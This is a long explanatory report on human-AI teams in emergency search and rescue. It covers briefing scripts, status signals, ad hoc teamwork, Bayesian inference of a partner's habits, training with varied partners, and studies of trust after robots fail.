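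Such rules have drawbacks. The program will block the drone even when a child is calling from the stairwell, so somebody needs the power to lift the rule quickly, and everyone needs to know who that is. A rule that the team hasn't heard about also makes the drone harder to predict, since it will stop at the stairwell door for no visible reason. And the rules can only cover dangers their writers have thought of.

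### A two-minute briefing

The commander can now use the last two minutes before the search to cover whatever the service has not already settled, and the table shows one way to do it. Klein and colleagues divide common ground into what people bring with them, the events so far and the current state of the work. The briefing also creates new agreements, which become common ground because everyone hears them at once.

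| What the commander says | Common ground it supplies |
|---|---|
| "We're looking for living people in a four-storey block. The east side has collapsed, and we have thirty minutes." | Current state, and the shared goal |
| "Level 1 is the ground floor, on the radio and on the map." | New agreement, in place of conventions that may differ |
| "One long whistle means get out." | New agreement, for the same reason |
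| "I decide who goes where. The medic decides who comes out first. The drone looks for people and marks them. The planner makes suggestions, and nobody moves on one until I say yes." | What members bring: roles |
| "The drone sees body heat. It can't see through concrete, and it can take a warm pipe for a person. A grey square on the map means it looked and saw nobody. A blank square means it hasn't looked." | What members bring: skills and their limits |
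| "The planner knows only what reaches it by radio or tablet. If you see something, report it." | What members bring: knowledge and its limits |
| "Another crew has already searched level 1 on the west side. The east stairs have lost several steps since then." | Events so far |
| "The drone can't enter a stairwell, because its downdraught could bring masonry down on you. Only I can lift that rule." | What members bring: a fixed limit, with its reason |
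| "The drone asks me before it leaves its wing. The planner asks me when two reports disagree." | New agreement: points at which an agent must ask |
| "Anyone who stops or changes job says so first, and that includes the drone when it needs charging." | New agreement: the Basic Compact, said aloud |
| "I've been on shift for eleven hours, so repeat anything I seem to miss. Medic, how about you?" | Current state: each person's condition |
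| "Now tell me where you're going first, and why." | A check on everything above |

The script is about 230 words. Saying it at a normal pace takes roughly a minute and a half, which leaves less than half a minute for answers. If time runs short, the last line is the one to keep. If the medic answers that she is going up the east stairs, the commander learns at once that she missed the line about the missing steps. The planner should answer with its first proposal, since a fluent summary would be little proof that it understood.

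The agents may also miss the briefing altogether. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, based its guide *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) on its own teams' experience with agents in shared workspaces. One of the guide's main points is that "for an agent, if it's not written down and accessible, it doesn't exist." If the commander talks to the medic on the pavement, nothing reaches the planner unless somebody keeps a radio channel open and software transcribes it. The medic would reasonably assume that the planner had heard about the east stairs, since everyone else had.

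A service can avoid part of this problem by writing the fixed lines in advance and loading them into the agents. Eight of the twelve lines, or 164 of the 230 words, would be much the same at every incident. If the medic also learned them in training, the commander could skip them and finish in about half a minute. But he can do that only if he is sure her service teaches the same lines, so a commander with a medic from the next county should probably say all twelve.

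### Signals during the search

A briefing goes out of date as soon as the situation changes. In *Let's Think Together!*, Schelble and colleagues (2022) studied what keeps a human-AI team's understanding of the work up to date. They used NeoCITIES, an emergency response simulation in which a team has a set time to allocate scarce resources. Some of the three-member teams were all human, and others had one or two AI members.

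Shared understanding grew in a similar way in all-human teams and teams with AI members, through repeated rounds of work, and communication sped it up. Talking about actions and explicitly sharing goals were particularly helpful in the teams with AI members. Those teams also trusted their AI teammates less, felt that they shared less understanding, and had mental models that matched inconsistently.

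This suggests that an agent's messages should mostly concern what it is doing and what it will do next. A medic can plan around "Moving to level 3, back in ten minutes" but not around "processing thermal data". Yurrita and colleagues similarly recommend that agents communicate in a straightforward, action-oriented way. The NeoCITIES simulation is very different from a collapsed building, but people in it had to coordinate with AI teammates under time pressure, which most of the guidelines' reviewers had no chance to do.

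Every message also takes time from the search. If the drone gives a five-second spoken update every 30 seconds for the remaining 28 minutes, the medic hears 56 updates and spends nearly five minutes listening, about a sixth of her search. If it speaks only when its plan changes, she might hear ten, which take less than a minute. But then she can't tell a drone with nothing to report from one that has crashed. A small light on her tablet that stays green while the drone is flying solves this and takes almost none of her attention, because she can ignore it until she needs it.

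Larson's trial shows how easily an agent can take over a conversation. Vero opened with an introduction of 140 to 150 words, about 11% of what it said in its first round. That implies it said about 1,300 words in 20 minutes, which would take nearly nine minutes at a normal pace. On average it talked more than the most talkative person on the team, although Larson had tried to make it speak about as often as a normal teammate. Larson attributes this mainly to the introduction. In the next round, which had no introduction, Vero no longer talked significantly more than the most talkative person.

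Larson also found that teams spoke less when members believed Vero understood who on the team was good at what. Each extra point in that belief, rated on a five-point scale, went with about 426 fewer words in the last round. Larson links this kind of result to research on air traffic controllers, in which teams with a strong shared picture of the work needed to talk less. The direction of cause is uncertain, since teams that talked a lot may have noticed more of Vero's mistakes. But the result supports the idea that a two-minute briefing can save more than two minutes later if it makes clear who knows what.

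### Catching up after an absence

Members of a rescue team regularly drop out of contact. The medic may spend six minutes in a gap under a slab with no radio signal while the other three keep changing the plan. When she comes out, she has missed events that the others now take for granted, and they may forget that she missed them.

An agent can help by keeping a record of what has changed since she last answered. The planner could send her a message like "West stairs closed. New casualty on level 2, conscious. Drone charging for eight minutes." She needs those three items and very little of the other traffic. Anthropic describes teaching agents to repeat key context so that a person can catch up quickly, to collect their questions so that the person can answer them together, and to limit how much each person sees at once. Some of its staff have an agent whose only job is to decide which messages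 people should see.

In a search, unlike in an office, a delayed message can be dangerous, so the planner has to decide which messages can wait. It could send the medic a trivial question while she is holding someone's airway open, or hold back a gas warning to send with other messages later. A fixed rule may be safer than letting the planner judge. For example, it could send anything about an escape route at once and hold everything else until she comes out.

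Agents could also tell people when a plan they approved has changed. On the flight to Miami, a program that kept a list of who had approved each route could have sent the dispatcher a one-line message when the controller reversed his change. This doesn't require much intelligence, but someone has to decide beforehand that the agent will do it.

### Explanations

Explanations take longer to absorb than status messages, so they have to be worth the extra time. Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, propose varying them from moment to moment. Explainable AI (XAI) systems show people why they produced a result. Fernando and colleagues note that most of these systems give everyone the same explanation, and that people in an emergency have no spare attention to ask for a different one.

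One proposed remedy is to estimate a person's workload, stress and trust from brain activity, heart signals and eye movements, and to adjust the agent's explanations to suit. An overloaded person gets a short summary. Someone who can't predict the agent gets the reason for its action. A person under stress may get only a statement of confidence, such as "High certainty: obstacle detected."

A team can use the simpler rules without accepting the sensors. For example, an agent can assume that a medic beside a casualty is overloaded instead of measuring her brain activity. The sensors also suit instant teams poorly, because the proposal's central trust model is personal to each user, and a team formed an hour ago is unlikely to have much data on anyone. Fernando and colleagues present a conceptual framework, so its effect on real teams is unknown.

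Their rule for winning back trust after an AI system performs badly also looks risky. They suggest corrective or reassuring explanations and signs of confidence that reinforce its competence. But a medic whose drone has just sent her to two warm pipes ought to trust it less. Reassurance would help only if the agent could truthfully say what had gone wrong and where its reports were still reliable.

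Experience affects how useful an explanation is. Fernando and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Paleja and colleagues as evidence that adjusting the level of detail in explanations helps novices under load but may frustrate experts. This fits the survey on gas incidents, in which the experts wanted the agent to do less. A likely reason is that experts can already work out most of what an explanation contains, so it takes up their attention and tells them little.

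In a mixed team, the same person may be an expert on one question and a novice on the next. The medic doesn't need the planner to explain why a casualty with a crushed chest takes priority over one with a broken wrist. She may well need to know why it is sending her the long way round to level 3, because she can't judge which floors will hold. The commander may well need the medical explanation but not the one about the route. The planner could use the roles in the briefing to work out what each person knows, and give them reasons only for decisions outside their own trade. Either of them could still ask for more.

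Explanations also work best before a disagreement becomes urgent. If the medic learns during the briefing that the planner avoids any route with a cracked beam, she can follow its detours during the search without asking about each one.

### Starting with people who trust each other

Much of the newest practical advice on human-agent teams comes from offices, where people have longer to get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Getting started checklist*, which covers a team's first two weeks, recommends starting with three to five people, one agent and one visible job, such as a morning summary that a person reviews for the first few days. It says high-trust teams work best for these first experiments. Once the agent has handled one kind of task well several times in a row, the team can let it do more on that task. In the longer guide, Anthropic says its engineers have had agents handle 500 bug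 fixes independently, though they did not start that way.

An instant team is the opposite in almost every respect. Its members have never worked together, it lasts for hours, and its agent's first job may be to find people who are dying. One likely reason for Anthropic's advice is that people who know each other can tell when something odd comes from the agent. A medic who gets an odd instruction in a team of strangers can't tell whether the planner has made a mistake or the commander works that way. Anthropic also points out in its training course that teams with agents tend to complete tasks faster, which makes errors and misunderstandings more damaging.

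Anthropic sells these agents, and it bases its advice on its own experience without comparing teams that started with high and low trust. The advice still seems sensible, and a rescue service can follow it by building trust in the drone before the emergency. A permanent training crew could train with the drone for several months, giving it harder jobs one at a time. The crew would have to repeat the tests after software updates, much as Anthropic advises teams to retest agents when the models change. On the day of an emergency, the commander could then say in his briefing, "Our training crew has flown this version on twelve exercises," and the medic would be relying on a third party's word.

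The medic can rely on that word only to the extent that the exercises resemble the building in front of her. A crew that has flown the same drone for months will also have stopped noticing its quirks. They are used to it always hesitating at doorways, so they don't think to mention it, and the medic takes the hesitation as a warning. The training crew should therefore run some exercises with medics who have never seen the drone, and write down every question those medics ask.

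## How can an agent adapt to people it has never met?

A training crew can record every question that medics ask about the drone, but on the day of a search the drone will work with a medic the crew never met. A briefing mostly tells people about the agent. The agent also has to learn about the people it works with, including how fast this medic works, which casualty she treats first, and what she expects but doesn't say.

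Stone and colleagues introduced this problem, ad hoc teamwork, with the story of a cyclist who falls and hurts himself in a foreign park. Several passers-by run to help. Someone should call an ambulance and someone else should check his breathing, but the helpers don't know who among them has a phone or first-aid training, and they don't all speak the same language.

Stone and colleagues made the problem manageable by assuming that everyone wants the same outcome, every teammate is competent enough to contribute, and nobody has coordinated beforehand. The designer controls only one agent, the newcomer, which has to work with teammates even if they are slow or run old software that nobody can change. The newcomer knows the kind of task and the range of teammates it might meet, though that range can be as loose as a limit on their speed.

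Following earlier work, *HOTSPOT* (Ribeiro, Henriques and colleagues, 2024) divides the newcomer's job into identifying the task, identifying how the teammates are doing it, and planning its own part. At the collapsed building, the commander announces the task, so the planning agent mainly has to learn how the medic works.

### Scoring a newcomer

Stone and colleagues also proposed a way to compare two candidate agents. Suppose a rescue service wants to choose between planner A and planner B. It picks a practice building and draws a team from its pool of responders that can search the building to an acceptable standard. It then replaces one member, chosen at random, with planner A and scores the team's search. Next, it repeats the search with planner B in the same place on the same team. The service does this with many buildings and teams, and the planner with the higher total score is the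 better ad hoc teammate for that pool.

A planner that works very well with its own developers gains no advantage from that here, because the teams change every round. But a service would have to adapt the procedure by swapping only the planner, since a planner can't stand in for a medic. It would also have to test planner B in a different building of similar difficulty, or have half the teams start with B, because people who have searched a building remember where the casualties were.

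A total can also hide a bad match. If planner A's teams reach 9, 9, 9 and 1 casualties while planner B's teams reach 6 each time, A has the higher total, 28 to 24. A service that can't choose which medic turns up might still prefer B. The procedure puts one newcomer into a team that already works well enough, whereas the members of an instant team are all new to each other.

### Working out what kind of partner she is

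One way to build an agent that can adapt to strangers is to give it a suitable behavior for each type of teammate, then let it work out which type it has met. The agent starts with a list of types and, for each one, a model of how likely such a teammate is to take each action. It also gives each type a probability, called its belief in that type, and updates these beliefs with Bayes' rule every time the teammate acts.

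For example, the planner may not know whether the medic goes first to the most severely injured casualty or to the nearest one, so it starts by treating the two as equally likely. She then walks past a man with a broken wrist to reach a woman with a crushed chest. According to the planner's model, a medic who puts severity first would do this with probability 0.9, and a medic who goes to the nearest casualty would do it with probability 0.3, perhaps because she had not noticed the man.

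The planner multiplies each belief by the matching probability. This gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for "most severe first" and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for "nearest first". The first number is three quarters of the total, so the belief in "most severe first" rises to 0.75. If she does the same thing again, the products are 0.675 and 0.075, and the belief rises to 0.90.

The planner now has to send a stretcher crew to wherever she will need it next. A wrong guess wastes 40 seconds, and asking her takes 6.

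| What the planner has seen | Belief in "most severe first" | Expected cost of guessing | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 20 seconds | 6 seconds | Ask |
| One such action | 0.75 | 10 seconds | 6 seconds | Ask |
| Two such actions | 0.90 | 4 seconds | 6 seconds | Act |

The expected time lost by guessing is 40 seconds times the chance of being wrong, so the planner should ask whenever it gives the likelier rule a probability below 0.85. If the medic's second action had been evidence against "most severe first", the probability of that rule would have dropped from 0.75 to 0.30, and the planner should still have asked.

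The threshold depends on the stakes. If a wrong guess would waste two minutes, the planner should act only above 0.95, so it should still ask after two actions. If the medic is holding someone's airway open and a question would delay her by 15 seconds, the planner should guess at 0.75. The computing agents that Ji and colleagues tested did not adjust to the stakes in this way, and acted almost as often when a mistake could spread as when it could not. A briefing can also spare the medic the question by giving the planner a better starting belief. If that belief starts at 0.8, a single action raises it to 0.92.

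The weak point is the 0.9 and the 0.3, which somebody has to estimate by watching many medics. The calculation also treats the two actions as independent evidence. If one cloud of dust hid both casualties she walked past, the second action adds very little, and the planner should stay close to 0.75 and ask her.

### Practising with many partners

Type inference needs a list of possible partner types, which is hard to write when the partners are people. An agent can instead practise with so many partners that it learns to cope with strangers in general.

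The simplest way to train an agent to cooperate is to let it play with copies of itself, a method called self-play. Self-play has produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go, but in cooperative games the agent picks up habits that its copies share and a new partner may not. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found such habits in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and score by delivering soup. They trained several agents separately and compared what each did when holding an onion in the corner of a ring-shaped kitchen. Some preferred to go round clockwise and others anticlockwise. Each choice works well with a copy, but two cooks with different habits may get in each other's way.

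Partner-population training makes use of these habits. Researchers first train several agents separately by self-play, so that each develops its own habits. They save early, middle and late versions of each agent to represent partners of different skill, and none of these versions learns any further. Then they train a new agent with a partner drawn from this population in each game. The new agent can't rely on any one partner's habits, because its next partner may not share them.

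Zhang and colleagues used six agents at three stages of training and changed the kitchen from game to game. As an extra exercise, the new agent had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner. Its scores with unfamiliar AI partners dropped clearly when the researchers removed this exercise.

They used a simpler game, in which two agents have to meet at one of two goals, to test whether training in varied places was enough to prepare an agent for new partners. One agent had trained with copies of itself, but with the goals in many different positions. With a new partner and new positions, it scored about half as much as the agent that had trained with both varied positions and a population of partners, because it had still formed habits that new partners didn't share.

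The partners in this population were no more varied than those in rival methods. On the researchers' measure of how differently partners behave in the same situation, the population scored 0.299, compared with 0.309 for an older method's population and 0.429 for one designed specifically for variety. The new agent still beat both methods in Overcooked. This suggests that much of its success came from training in varied kitchens or from the prediction exercise, and that adding more kinds of partner may have limited value.

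*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) combines practice partners with type inference in a system called TALENTS. A neural network trained on recorded games from a population of agents compresses each player's behaviour into a short code that predicts the player's next few actions. Grouping similar codes produces the types, so nobody has to list them by hand. An agent then trains with simulated partners of every type. When it meets a stranger, it compares the stranger's actions with what each type would have done and shifts its belief towards the types that predict best.

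### Choosing what a stranger would also choose

An agent can also look for choices that an independent partner would make for the same reasons. Researchers call this zero-shot coordination when the partners trained separately and have never practiced together.

Suppose two services each have a planning agent, and the agents must send their crews to the same door without communicating. The building has nine identical grey doors 50 metres away and one red door 55 metres away. If each agent picks a grey door at random, they will match one time in nine. If both choose the red door because it is the only one that stands out, they will match every time, though their crews must travel five metres farther. An agent trained with copies of itself might have learned to choose the third grey door from the left, which works every time with a copy but hardly ever with an agent it has never met.

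Language-model agents may be well suited to working with strangers because they can use the meanings of things to coordinate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that they have a strong tendency to do this. For example, a planner would probably pick "main entrance" over "door 7", and so would most people. But the paper's tests paired agents with other agents, so they do not show that a medic would make the same choices as a language model.

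The paper also proposes giving every agent the same short written statement of general principles for coordinating. Rescue services do something similar for people when they agree on a whistle signal, and an agent's instructions could easily include such a statement.

### Robots that join in

In 2021 João Ribeiro and his co-workers published BOPA, a method for a robot that joins someone without knowing which of several tasks that person is doing. The robot has a model of each possible task and watches how the scene changes. If its partner ends up one square closer to the left-hand button, the robot rates tasks that involve that button as more likely. The researchers also ran the method on a real robot that helped a person, and reported that it coped with human teammates, who don't always take the best action.

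Ribeiro's doctoral thesis, *Ad Hoc Teamwork in Realistic Environments* (2025), reports simulations in which agents had to press several buttons at the same time, and the newcomer did not know which of three button arrangements was in use. The table shows the average number of steps to finish on the largest grid, five squares by five.

| Simulated partner | Newcomer that knew the task | Newcomer using BOPA | Newcomer moving at random |
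|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | 5.3 | 5.8 | 104.7 |
| Does nothing 30% of the time | 6.7 | 8.5 | 103.3 |
| Moves at random | 85.7 | 168.8 | 1,120.4 |

With a competent partner, the newcomer took only half a step longer than an agent that knew the task. With a partner that moved at random, it took about twice as long, because random movements sometimes point to the wrong task. An exhausted medic who wanders down the wrong corridor would mislead the planner in the same way.

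BOPA also chooses each action with a probability that depends on its beliefs, without weighing the consequences of mistakes as the planner in the example above does. If the planner chose this way with a belief of 0.75 in the more likely rule, it would act on "nearest first" a quarter of the time and be wrong 37.5% of the time. It would lose 15 seconds on average, compared with 10 if it always followed the more likely rule.

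Ribeiro and colleagues later used a similar method on a robot that could not see its human partner. The person had to collect three balls, which stood for toxic waste, and drop them into the robot's container, which was possible only when both were at the same spot. The robot knew that the balls were in one of two arrangements, but not which one. On each turn it could move, stay where it was, or ask the person out loud where they were, so asking used up a turn.

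Seven members of the researchers' laboratory took part in nine trials. The teams always finished in close to the best possible number of turns, even though the software got only 59% of spoken phrases exactly right. When a phrase contained the person's location, the robot identified the right place 74% of the time.

In one simulation, researchers removed the robot's ability to ask questions. A robot that knew the arrangement did just as well without them, because it could go to the balls and wait, but a robot that didn't know it became significantly slower. Asking was worth a turn only when the answer could change what the robot did next, as the stretcher crew calculation would suggest.

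Nine trials with colleagues are a small test, though, and choosing between two arrangements is far easier than working out how a stranger treats casualties. The experiment's seven measures did not include the participants' opinions of the robot.

Questions are also less valuable when the agent may mishear the answers. Suppose the planner understands the medic's answer only three times in four and otherwise learns nothing. At a belief of 0.75, asking takes 6 seconds and leaves a one-in-four chance of having to guess anyway, for an expected delay of 8.5 seconds. That is still better than the 10 seconds expected from guessing immediately, but the planner should now stop asking once its belief reaches 0.80 instead of 0.85.

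### Strangers in the kitchen

Most newer tests with people use Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues report more than 700 Overcooked papers on zero-shot coordination. They recruited 73 people online, and everyone played a short game with each of six agents in random order. The agent that had trained with varied partners and kitchens scored significantly higher than the other five, although it had never seen the test kitchens and four of the others had trained on them. Participants also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

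The agent also seems to have estimated its partners' skill. With a well-trained AI partner, it put its last onion in the nearest pot and expected the partner to add one too. With a poorly trained partner, it put the onion in the other pot, so that at least one soup would be ready to cook. The researchers also read its skill estimates for human players from its internal state. On average, the people it placed in the most skilled group reported the most experience with the game, though the match was loose. A planner that adjusted like this could give a volunteer simpler jobs than it gives an experienced medic.

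An earlier paper on TALENTS, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), gathered data from 119 people, who each played three four-minute rounds with different agents. TALENTS earned significantly higher team scores than the two agents it was compared with. People also rated it higher for trust and for how smoothly the team worked, but the paper reports this difference for only one of the two comparisons. The researchers excluded inactive and careless participants, and the degrees of freedom in their statistics imply that the score analysis included about 86 people and the ratings analysis about 64.

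Scores and ratings in these studies mostly favoured the same agent, which is encouraging. But a burnt soup harms nobody, and players could see the whole kitchen. Nearly all of the tests paired one person with one agent. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) describes a 30-person study that also put two people in a kitchen with one agent. This is closer to the collapsed building, where the planner might adapt to the medic in a way that the commander finds harder to follow.

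### Agents that run on language models

Language-model agents can learn about a partner by reading a description or asking a question, without thousands of practice games. They still need to judge when the partner should do the work. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, tested this judgment in a maze that an agent and a person had to solve together. On each turn the agent either moved or handed the move to the person, and the researchers varied which of them had the shorter route.

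Of the four models tested, those that could reliably solve the maze alone handed over about 80% of first moves when the person had the shorter route, and almost none when the person had no advantage. Command R, a weaker model, did not distinguish between the two cases. Li and colleagues point out that an agent that rarely involves people may be dividing the work correctly, so how often it asks for help is a poor measure of teamwork.

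The comparison was easy in the maze because routes can be compared by length. The planner has no such measure for whether it or the medic would better judge which casualty can wait. It may also overestimate its own ability and keep decisions it ought to hand over.

An agent that consults a language model before every action may also act too late. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proposes using the model in advance to write a policy tree, a branching set of conditions that lead to actions. The model finds and revises the branches that work badly, and the agent then follows the finished tree when it plays with people. A rescue service could read a short tree and correct it before an emergency. But the tree covers only the situations that its makers or the model thought of, and a collapsed building is likely to produce others.

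### People who do not fit the model

Many of these methods assume that a teammate's behavior is fixed and that the newcomer has to discover it. Nigam (2026) makes this assumption explicit in *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams*. In her formal version of the problem, each teammate follows a fixed policy that the newcomer doesn't know. A teammate may be a person biased towards certain goals or a rescue robot that takes more risks than the others, but it does not change in response to the newcomer.

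People change their behaviour in response to the agent. Suppose the planner sees the medic go to the nearest casualty and concludes that this is her rule. In fact, she saw the stretcher crew that the planner had sent heading for the most severe casualty and decided that he had enough help. If the planner now sends the crew to the nearest casualty to suit her, she may switch to the most severe one, and she and the crew can keep ending up at different casualties. Stone and colleagues recognised in 2010 that even simple cases become intricate when the teammate adapts, and many methods since then have avoided the difficulty.

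An agent can also make use of people's ability to adapt. Stone and colleagues describe a puzzle in which two players take turns at three slot machines. Suppose the machines pay 10, 8 and 5 on average. The expert knows this and can play all three. The learner can play only the two worse machines and always picks the one with the higher average so far. It has played each once, getting 4 from the better machine and 5 from the worse, so it would pick the worse one next. If the expert plays the middle machine instead of the best one and gets 8, the learner sees that machine's average rise to 6 and switches to it. The expert gives up about 2 on that one turn, and the team gains about 3 on each of the learner's remaining turns. Similarly, a drone might spend ten seconds showing a medic how it marks a casualty, if enough of the search is left for her to benefit.

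People can also make their intentions easier to infer. In *Reasoning about Human Behavior in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Suriadinata, Macke and colleagues (2021) studied how people behave when a teammate has to work out what they are doing. One instruction, shown in Suriadinata's slides on the study, *Human Behavior in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, told participants to walk to a particular room and let a nurse know where they were going without talking. People did not move optimally, but their movements revealed where they were going when they had explicit instructions. So it may help to tell the medic that the planner is watching her route.

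### The medic who is on no list

A medic may also follow a rule that is missing from the planner, such as treating children first. The probabilities the planner assigns to its two rules must still add up to 1, so it will come to assign a high probability to one of them even though both are wrong. If a children-first medic walks past the nearer casualty half the time, she will do so twice in a row a quarter of the time, and the planner will then assign a 90% probability to the severity-first rule.

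One remedy is to add a "none of these" type, under which the medic is equally likely to take either action. Suppose the planner starts with 0.4 on each of the two rules and 0.2 on "none of these". After two actions that fit "most severe first", it gives that rule a probability of 0.79 instead of 0.90. Guessing now would lose about 8 seconds on average, so the planner asks, and the medic can tell it about the children. The drawback is that the planner asks an extra question of some medics who really do put severity first.

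In one of Ribeiro's simulations, a newcomer joins a team that has to catch moving prey. A newcomer that stored a separate way of playing for each past team averaged 90 points with the team it knew, but 82 and 79 with two unfamiliar teams. Another, which had also learned how the simulated world behaved and used that to plan its moves, averaged between 90 and 93 with all three. In the smallest simulated world, both newcomers scored about the same with unfamiliar teams as with the one they knew. Nigam's method does well if its library holds at least some relevant skills, but can struggle if it holds none.

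Ribeiro also found that, with one unfamiliar team, newcomers using hand-written models of their teammates did worse than newcomers using models learned from experience. He suspects that the hand-written models were too certain, so they misdirected the planning whenever the agent misidentified its team. A planner with firm rules about how medics behave could do more harm than one with vague rules.

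Medics also change their minds. Suppose the medic puts severity first ten times in a row, then starts taking whoever is nearest when the ceiling begins to creak. Each of the first ten actions triples the planner's odds in favor of severity, which reach about 59,000 to one. Each contrary action divides those odds by seven, so it would take six to reverse them. TALENTS allows for partners who switch by using a method called fixed share. If the planner set aside 10% of its belief after every action and spread it evenly over the two rules, the odds would stay low enough for two contrary actions to reverse them.

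### Would people rather have the better partner or the predictable one?

An agent that switches quickly follows the medic better, but she may find it harder to predict. Klein and colleagues raised the same problem with adaptive automation. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, concludes that people need to understand and predict a robot while working with it.

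The Overcooked results do not show which one people would choose. Participants who played with TALENTS scored higher with it than with either alternative but did not clearly trust it more than both. Zhang and colleagues' participants liked the highest-scoring agent best, but that agent may also have been the easiest to work with.

A proper test would have to separate the two qualities. Researchers could give each person one agent that follows a simple rule and another that scores 10% higher by changing its approach, then let them choose a partner for a final round with money at stake. Some of the tools already exist. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) hides which agent a participant is playing with, records collisions and asks the participant how well they coordinated with it. *CooT* (2025) asks participants to rank their partners from best to worst.

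Until someone runs that test, the planner could adapt and stay predictable by announcing each change. When its belief passes the threshold, it could show "Assuming worst first" on the medic's tablet and keep to that rule until she corrects it or her actions clearly contradict it. She can read the message in about a second, and she no longer has to guess what the planner has inferred about her.

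## What happens when a new agent fails before it has earned trust?

An agent that announces its assumptions will still get some of them wrong, possibly in the first five minutes. Suppose the drone's first casualty marker turns out to be a warm pipe, and the medic has nothing else to judge the drone by. If she initially thought the drone was equally likely to be good (right 95% of the time) or poor (right 70% of the time), then by Bayes' rule her belief that it is good should fall from 50% to 14%, because a poor drone makes such mistakes six times as often. If the drone had first led her to four real casualties, her belief would have risen to 77%, and the same mistake would have lowered it to 36%.

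The drone regains trust slowly because each correct report raises the odds in its favour by a factor of only about 1.36. It takes six correct reports to undo the one mistake, and the medic may not see six more in a thirty-minute search. Researchers who study trust repair, meaning actions intended to restore trust after a failure, mostly ask whether an agent can speed up this recovery by what it says or does next.

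### Three minutes of silence

In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) staged an early failure to see how people would react. Over four days in December 2023, they invited visitors at a former department store in Bristol to search a room with two robots. The 22 participants were 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter. Fifteen had no experience with robots, and the other seven had a little.

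Each participant played a firefighter checking a burnt building for gas leaks with two knee-high rovers, one with a red flag and one with a blue flag. The participant walked around a space of about 200 square metres and scanned codes with a tablet. Five codes stood for safe valves and earned one point each. The other five stood for damaged pipes, where the participant had to press a button to call a rover, which drove over and pointed its camera at a lower code for ten seconds. Each of these joint inspections earned five points. Two researchers secretly drove the rovers and answered the calls, and no participant voiced suspicion of this.

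The calls worked throughout for half the participants, but for the other half the rovers stopped responding after three minutes. The tablet reported a possible communications problem and then answered every call with "Robot is unavailable", while the rovers continued their rounds. At the six-minute mark it reported that communications were back, and the rovers again came when called.

Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues (2024), in *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, analysed the same experiment and reported the trust scores as percentages. The table shows the two groups' averages.

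| | Calls worked throughout | Three-minute outage |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robots afterwards | 81.1% | 60.5% |
| Messages sent to the blue rover | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| Messages sent to the red rover | 5.1 | 17.3 |
| Time taken | 6 min 15 s | 8 min 28 s |
| Codes scanned alone | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Joint inspections with a rover | 4.9 | 4.4 |

The trust scores are the most informative result. The extra messages were probably repeated calls to rovers that could not answer, and people may keep calling whether they trust a rover or have given up on it. The extra time, 2 minutes 13 seconds, is shorter than the outage, so participants may have spent most of it waiting.

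After the search, trust was significantly lower in the outage group than in the group whose rovers kept working, partly because trust rose in the second group. Trust in the outage group fell from 73.3% to 60.5%, but with 11 people in that group, the fall could be due to chance.

Participants in the outage group still completed almost as many joint inspections as the others. They had little choice, because only a rover could finish those tasks. The medic is in the same position if the drone carries the only thermal camera, so her continued use of the drone would be weak evidence that she trusts it.

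### One silence, several readings

Milivojevic and colleagues interviewed participants afterwards and got very different accounts of the same three minutes. Some thought the rovers were doing something more important, while others assumed a signal fault. Others called the robots rude or selfish, and one argued that a person who understood the mission ought to take priority over machines that were "just doing their thing". Another participant first suspected a fault but began to question the robots' integrity after three or four refusals.

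Participants had read on the tablet that there might be a communications problem, which hinted at the right explanation, but they could also see the rovers driving normally. Several found a refusal more annoying when the rover was right beside them, and the word "unavailable" didn't fit a rover that had just driven past.

These teams lacked common ground about what silence meant. One group in the campus search by Nova and colleagues had settled this before it started. The Bristol participants had practised calling a rover but had apparently not agreed with anyone on what it meant if the rover did not come, so they guessed by analogy with people. The rovers also kept only part of the Basic Compact. The tablet showed that they had dropped out but gave only a hint of the reason and no sign of how long the outage would last.

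How people interpret the failure matters because each explanation calls for a different response. If the link is down, the medic should shout or wave, and she has no reason to doubt the drone's casualty reports. If the drone is busy, she should wait. If it is ignoring her, the commander needs to know. In Bristol, the most common first response was to call the other rover, which made sense if one robot had broken down but couldn't help if the link to both had failed.

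Webb and colleagues point out that people may have lost trust in the communications channel rather than the robots, and the questionnaire could not distinguish between the two. People also formed firm views from very little evidence. One participant thought the blue rover moved at almost half the speed of the red one, though the two had identical hardware and ran at about the same speed.

Some participants said they could trust the rovers again once the calls worked, though usually less than before. One described having "half trust" because the robot might cut out again. That seems reasonable for someone who never learned what caused the outage.

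Milivojevic and colleagues describe their small experiment as exploratory. Nobody was in danger, and two emergency professionals are too few to show whether training changes the reaction. The researchers had the rovers start working again without an apology or explanation, so the experiment cannot show which kind of repair works best.

### Sorry, because, or just working again

Three other experiments did compare responses to a failure, and all three used a simulated search.

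Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tested the effect of explaining a robot's refusal to help. They had 38 people play a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help for 30 seconds because it was helping someone leave the building, but the player could not see this. Half the players read only "I'm busy," while the other half learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. After that, the robot behaved the same way for everyone.

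Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, tested an apology on 64 civilians and 65 soldiers. Participants watched videos of two house searches guided by a drone, filmed from the searcher's point of view. On the second floor, the drone reported that the area was clear, and the searcher then ran into a thief or a smoking bomb that failed to explode. The drone then apologized to half the participants and attributed the error to a faulty sensor, while it said nothing to the others.

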